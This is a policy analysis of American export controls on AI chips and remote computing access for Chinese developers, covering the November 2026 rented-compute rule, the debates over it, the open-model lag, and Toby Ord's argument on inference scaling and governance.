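A company denied one form of access to AI can often turn to another. If a Chinese developer can't buy Nvidia's best chips, it may be able to rent them. If it can't rent them, it can pay to use another company's model, and if that company closes its account, it can download an open-weight one. But each alternative is more limited. The developer can train any model it likes on its own chips, but it can use rented chips only until the owner ends the contract. Through a model service, it gets only the model's answers. An open-weight model is usually somewhat behind the best models and still needs chips to run.

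Controls on access to a model can also take effect faster than controls on chips. Anthropic could switch off Fable on the evening of the June 2026 order, but officials have no way to disable chips that have already reached China.

### Controls on chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. It relies on Nvidia, its distributors and foreign customs officers to notice when a buyer is a front for someone else. An estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which suggests that they have often failed to notice. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

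Frequent changes to the rules have created other gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this left an opening for Chinese companies' operations outside China to buy advanced chips. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that such purchases needed a licence. Nobody outside the government knew how many chips had already shipped, and the guidance let data centres keep using them.

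Some sales to China itself are now legal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers, so that nobody barred from buying the chips can use them remotely.

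### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Many Chinese customers had reserved computing power for five to seven years.

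A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on shipping chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule treats a company as based where its ultimate parent is, so it covers a Japanese data centre that serves a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

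"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on:

TPP of an H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit is therefore equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's Japanese order was about 45 times as large.

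The limit is low enough to make training a frontier model impractical. A site just under it, running at 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which the European Union's AI Act applies extra requirements to a model. It would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's AI safety law.

The limit restricts running models much less than training them. Four racks of 72 GB200 chips each would stay within it, and by Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, they could serve up to about 45,000 people at once. The rule adds together sites that are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company could rent small amounts of compute from many unconnected sites. This would work for serving customers, though poorly for training a large model.

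Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The penalty for not having one is "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. That exemption may be hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can also run a chatbot.

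The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can qualify for an exclusion if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the new country licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exclusion does not cover the separate worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers.

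The same rule formally abolished the Biden-era framework, including its export category for the weights of certain closed models. The government had never enforced the framework, so protecting those weights still depends mainly on developers' own security.

### Arguments over the rule

The case for the rule is that a chip does the same work whether its user owns it or rents it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between the two, according to Rogelberg. But he called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied that it was a loophole. Renting did give the United States an advantage over selling, because a chip's owner can cut off a renter. That advantage was of little use if no official was prepared to order a cut-off.

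The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that they supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. Most of that is probably ByteDance, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, within an estimated range of 10,000 to 200,000. One argument for the exemption is that American intelligence agencies can watch a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, which may be why Chinese companies have preferred to rent outside the United States. Some of ByteDance's chips may also serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still has a 19.9% stake. But if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips, the chips' location should make no difference.

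Other critics object to how the government made the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice. The public could therefore comment only afterwards, until January 19, 2027. Months of notice would have given Chinese customers time to stock up, which is a fair reason for haste. The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster call "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centre deals. These are harder to defend, since companies had two official opinions to rely on.

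The countries that host data centres bear much of the cost. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stopped even before the rule came out, while the country faced a smuggling investigation and possible new controls (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that the projects most at risk are those that rely on Chinese demand.

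Both Malaysia and Singapore chose to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply, and Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Their response suggests that the United States can enforce controls well beyond its borders as long as other countries need its chips. Chips may still leak, however. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate, expects smugglers to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. After the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese cloud companies' leasing of overseas data centres would double between 2026 and 2029.

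### Did earlier controls slow Chinese developers?

The controls almost certainly left Chinese companies with fewer chips than they wanted. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute, the whole country had about 2 million, little more than OpenAI alone. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to get American chips. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services. Pilz told Rogelberg that renting American chips was "still the best thing they can get their hands on".

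It is much less clear that the shortage delayed their models. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth as many chips as an American one, and both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate. The Chinese developer would reach the American developer's present stock in about 2.4 years. If chips were all that mattered, its models would be about that far behind. Yet in 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by about four months.

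Rented chips, distillation and efficient training methods such as DeepSeek's probably account for much of the difference. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, so the controls may have turned a tie into a four-month lag, or they may have had almost no effect. The chip shortage is more likely to have limited how many customers Chinese developers could serve.

### What a delay of four months is worth

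The four-month gap between open and closed models is the strongest argument against restricting access, because a restriction on closed models works only until an open model catches up. Stewart reported the figure on June 1, 2026, using Epoch AI's measurements since January. The average gap on Epoch AI's index of general capability was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025. The estimate predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have changed. It also averages many skills, so the gap in hacking could be larger or smaller than the gap in mathematics.

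If the lag stays at four months, each new frontier model can give defenders with early access another four-month lead. That lead becomes more valuable if progress speeds up, because more happens in each month.

How much defenders gain depends on what they can finish in that time. The makers of common software can often release a fix within weeks, but a hospital may run machines that nobody has updated for years and that it cannot replace in four months. Protection against a new biological weapon could require vaccines, factories and stockpiles, which usually take years. A short delay is therefore a reasonable policy for flaws in common software, but it is weak for biology because a restriction there would have to last much longer to help as much.

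A bank that gets a better model four months before its rivals may win some customers but will seldom drive those rivals out of business. Four months is also short compared with the time it takes to buy and test equipment in an ordinary arms programme. The same lead could matter more in a war already under way. It could also matter a great deal if developers use their best models to build the next ones, since an early lead might then grow.

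### Do open weights matter less if models think for longer?

An open-weight model is useful only to someone who can run it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that this limits the importance of open weights, and will limit it further as models use more compute for each answer. He makes this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and, more cautiously, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

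For years, developers improved their models mainly by training them with more compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, could also do better by working longer on each question. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two methods:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

Increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute fivefold, and a 10,000-fold increase in inference matches about a 630-fold increase in training. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could, with 10,000 times as much inference, perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. Its training compute would be below the legal thresholds in both Europe and California, even though it could perform like a model above both. Ord notes that existing techniques often reach a plateau where more inference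 stops helping, so the rule can't hold indefinitely.

If each task needs 100 times as much computing, a given stock of chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Someone who steals the weights saves the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. For the same reason, an open-weight model would be less attractive to users and less worrying to governments. In the later paper, Ord makes an important exception for a person who wants help with one chemical weapon, since that person needs very few answers and can afford to spend heavily on each. Heavier inference makes such a person more dangerous because it brings more of the weaker models up to the necessary level.

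Figures from 2026 support both the argument and the exception. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 can serve about 11,400 chatbot users at once, but only about 285 agents with prompts of 128,000 tokens, or somewhat more if the agents can reuse stored context. A government that wanted a million such agents would need about 3,500 racks, or 250,000 chips, and export controls could make those hard to get. But 285 agents might be enough for a criminal gang. Renting the rack would cost about $16,500 a day at the late-November price of a B200, and the gang could recover that with one successful ransom.

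Ord's case also assumes that developers put most of their additional computing into answering users, and the evidence for this is mixed. Agent traffic grew in 2026, as he would have expected. But OpenAI still used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, and the rising rents for tightly connected clusters in November suggest that large training runs still mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved on its predecessor at a lower cost, so its gains can't have come simply from spending more on each answer.

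Developers can also use heavy inference during training, which makes the weights matter more. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It searched through thousands of possible moves before each turn, and its developers trained a network to predict the moves the search would choose. They then ran the search with the improved network and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with the search, well above the best human players. The network alone reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Much of the skill that had once required a search was now in the weights, so anyone with a copy could use it with little compute.

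As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a developer succeed with this repeated process on a language model, and it may work only in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But ordinary distillation does something similar between companies, because an open-weight developer can train its model to quickly give answers that a closed model took a long time to produce. To that extent, open weights remain important even as frontier models use more inference.

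Ord's argument implies that who has chips matters more when each answer takes more computing. But providers can spread inference over many small data centres, which makes the chips harder to monitor, so Ord expects export controls and customer checks to become less effective. Under the November rule, for example, a Chinese company can still rent from many unconnected sites below the limit.

His point about training thresholds has held up better. He suggests that regulators rely more on tests of what a model can do with plenty of compute for each answer, though he doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds, because the strongest models still use a great deal of training compute. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to classify models by capability as well as by training compute, while California's law does not. The American order of June 2026 already uses a test of hacking ability to decide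 which models it covers. How well the test works will depend partly on how long testers let a model run, since an attacker with a rented rack could leave it working on one target for weeks.
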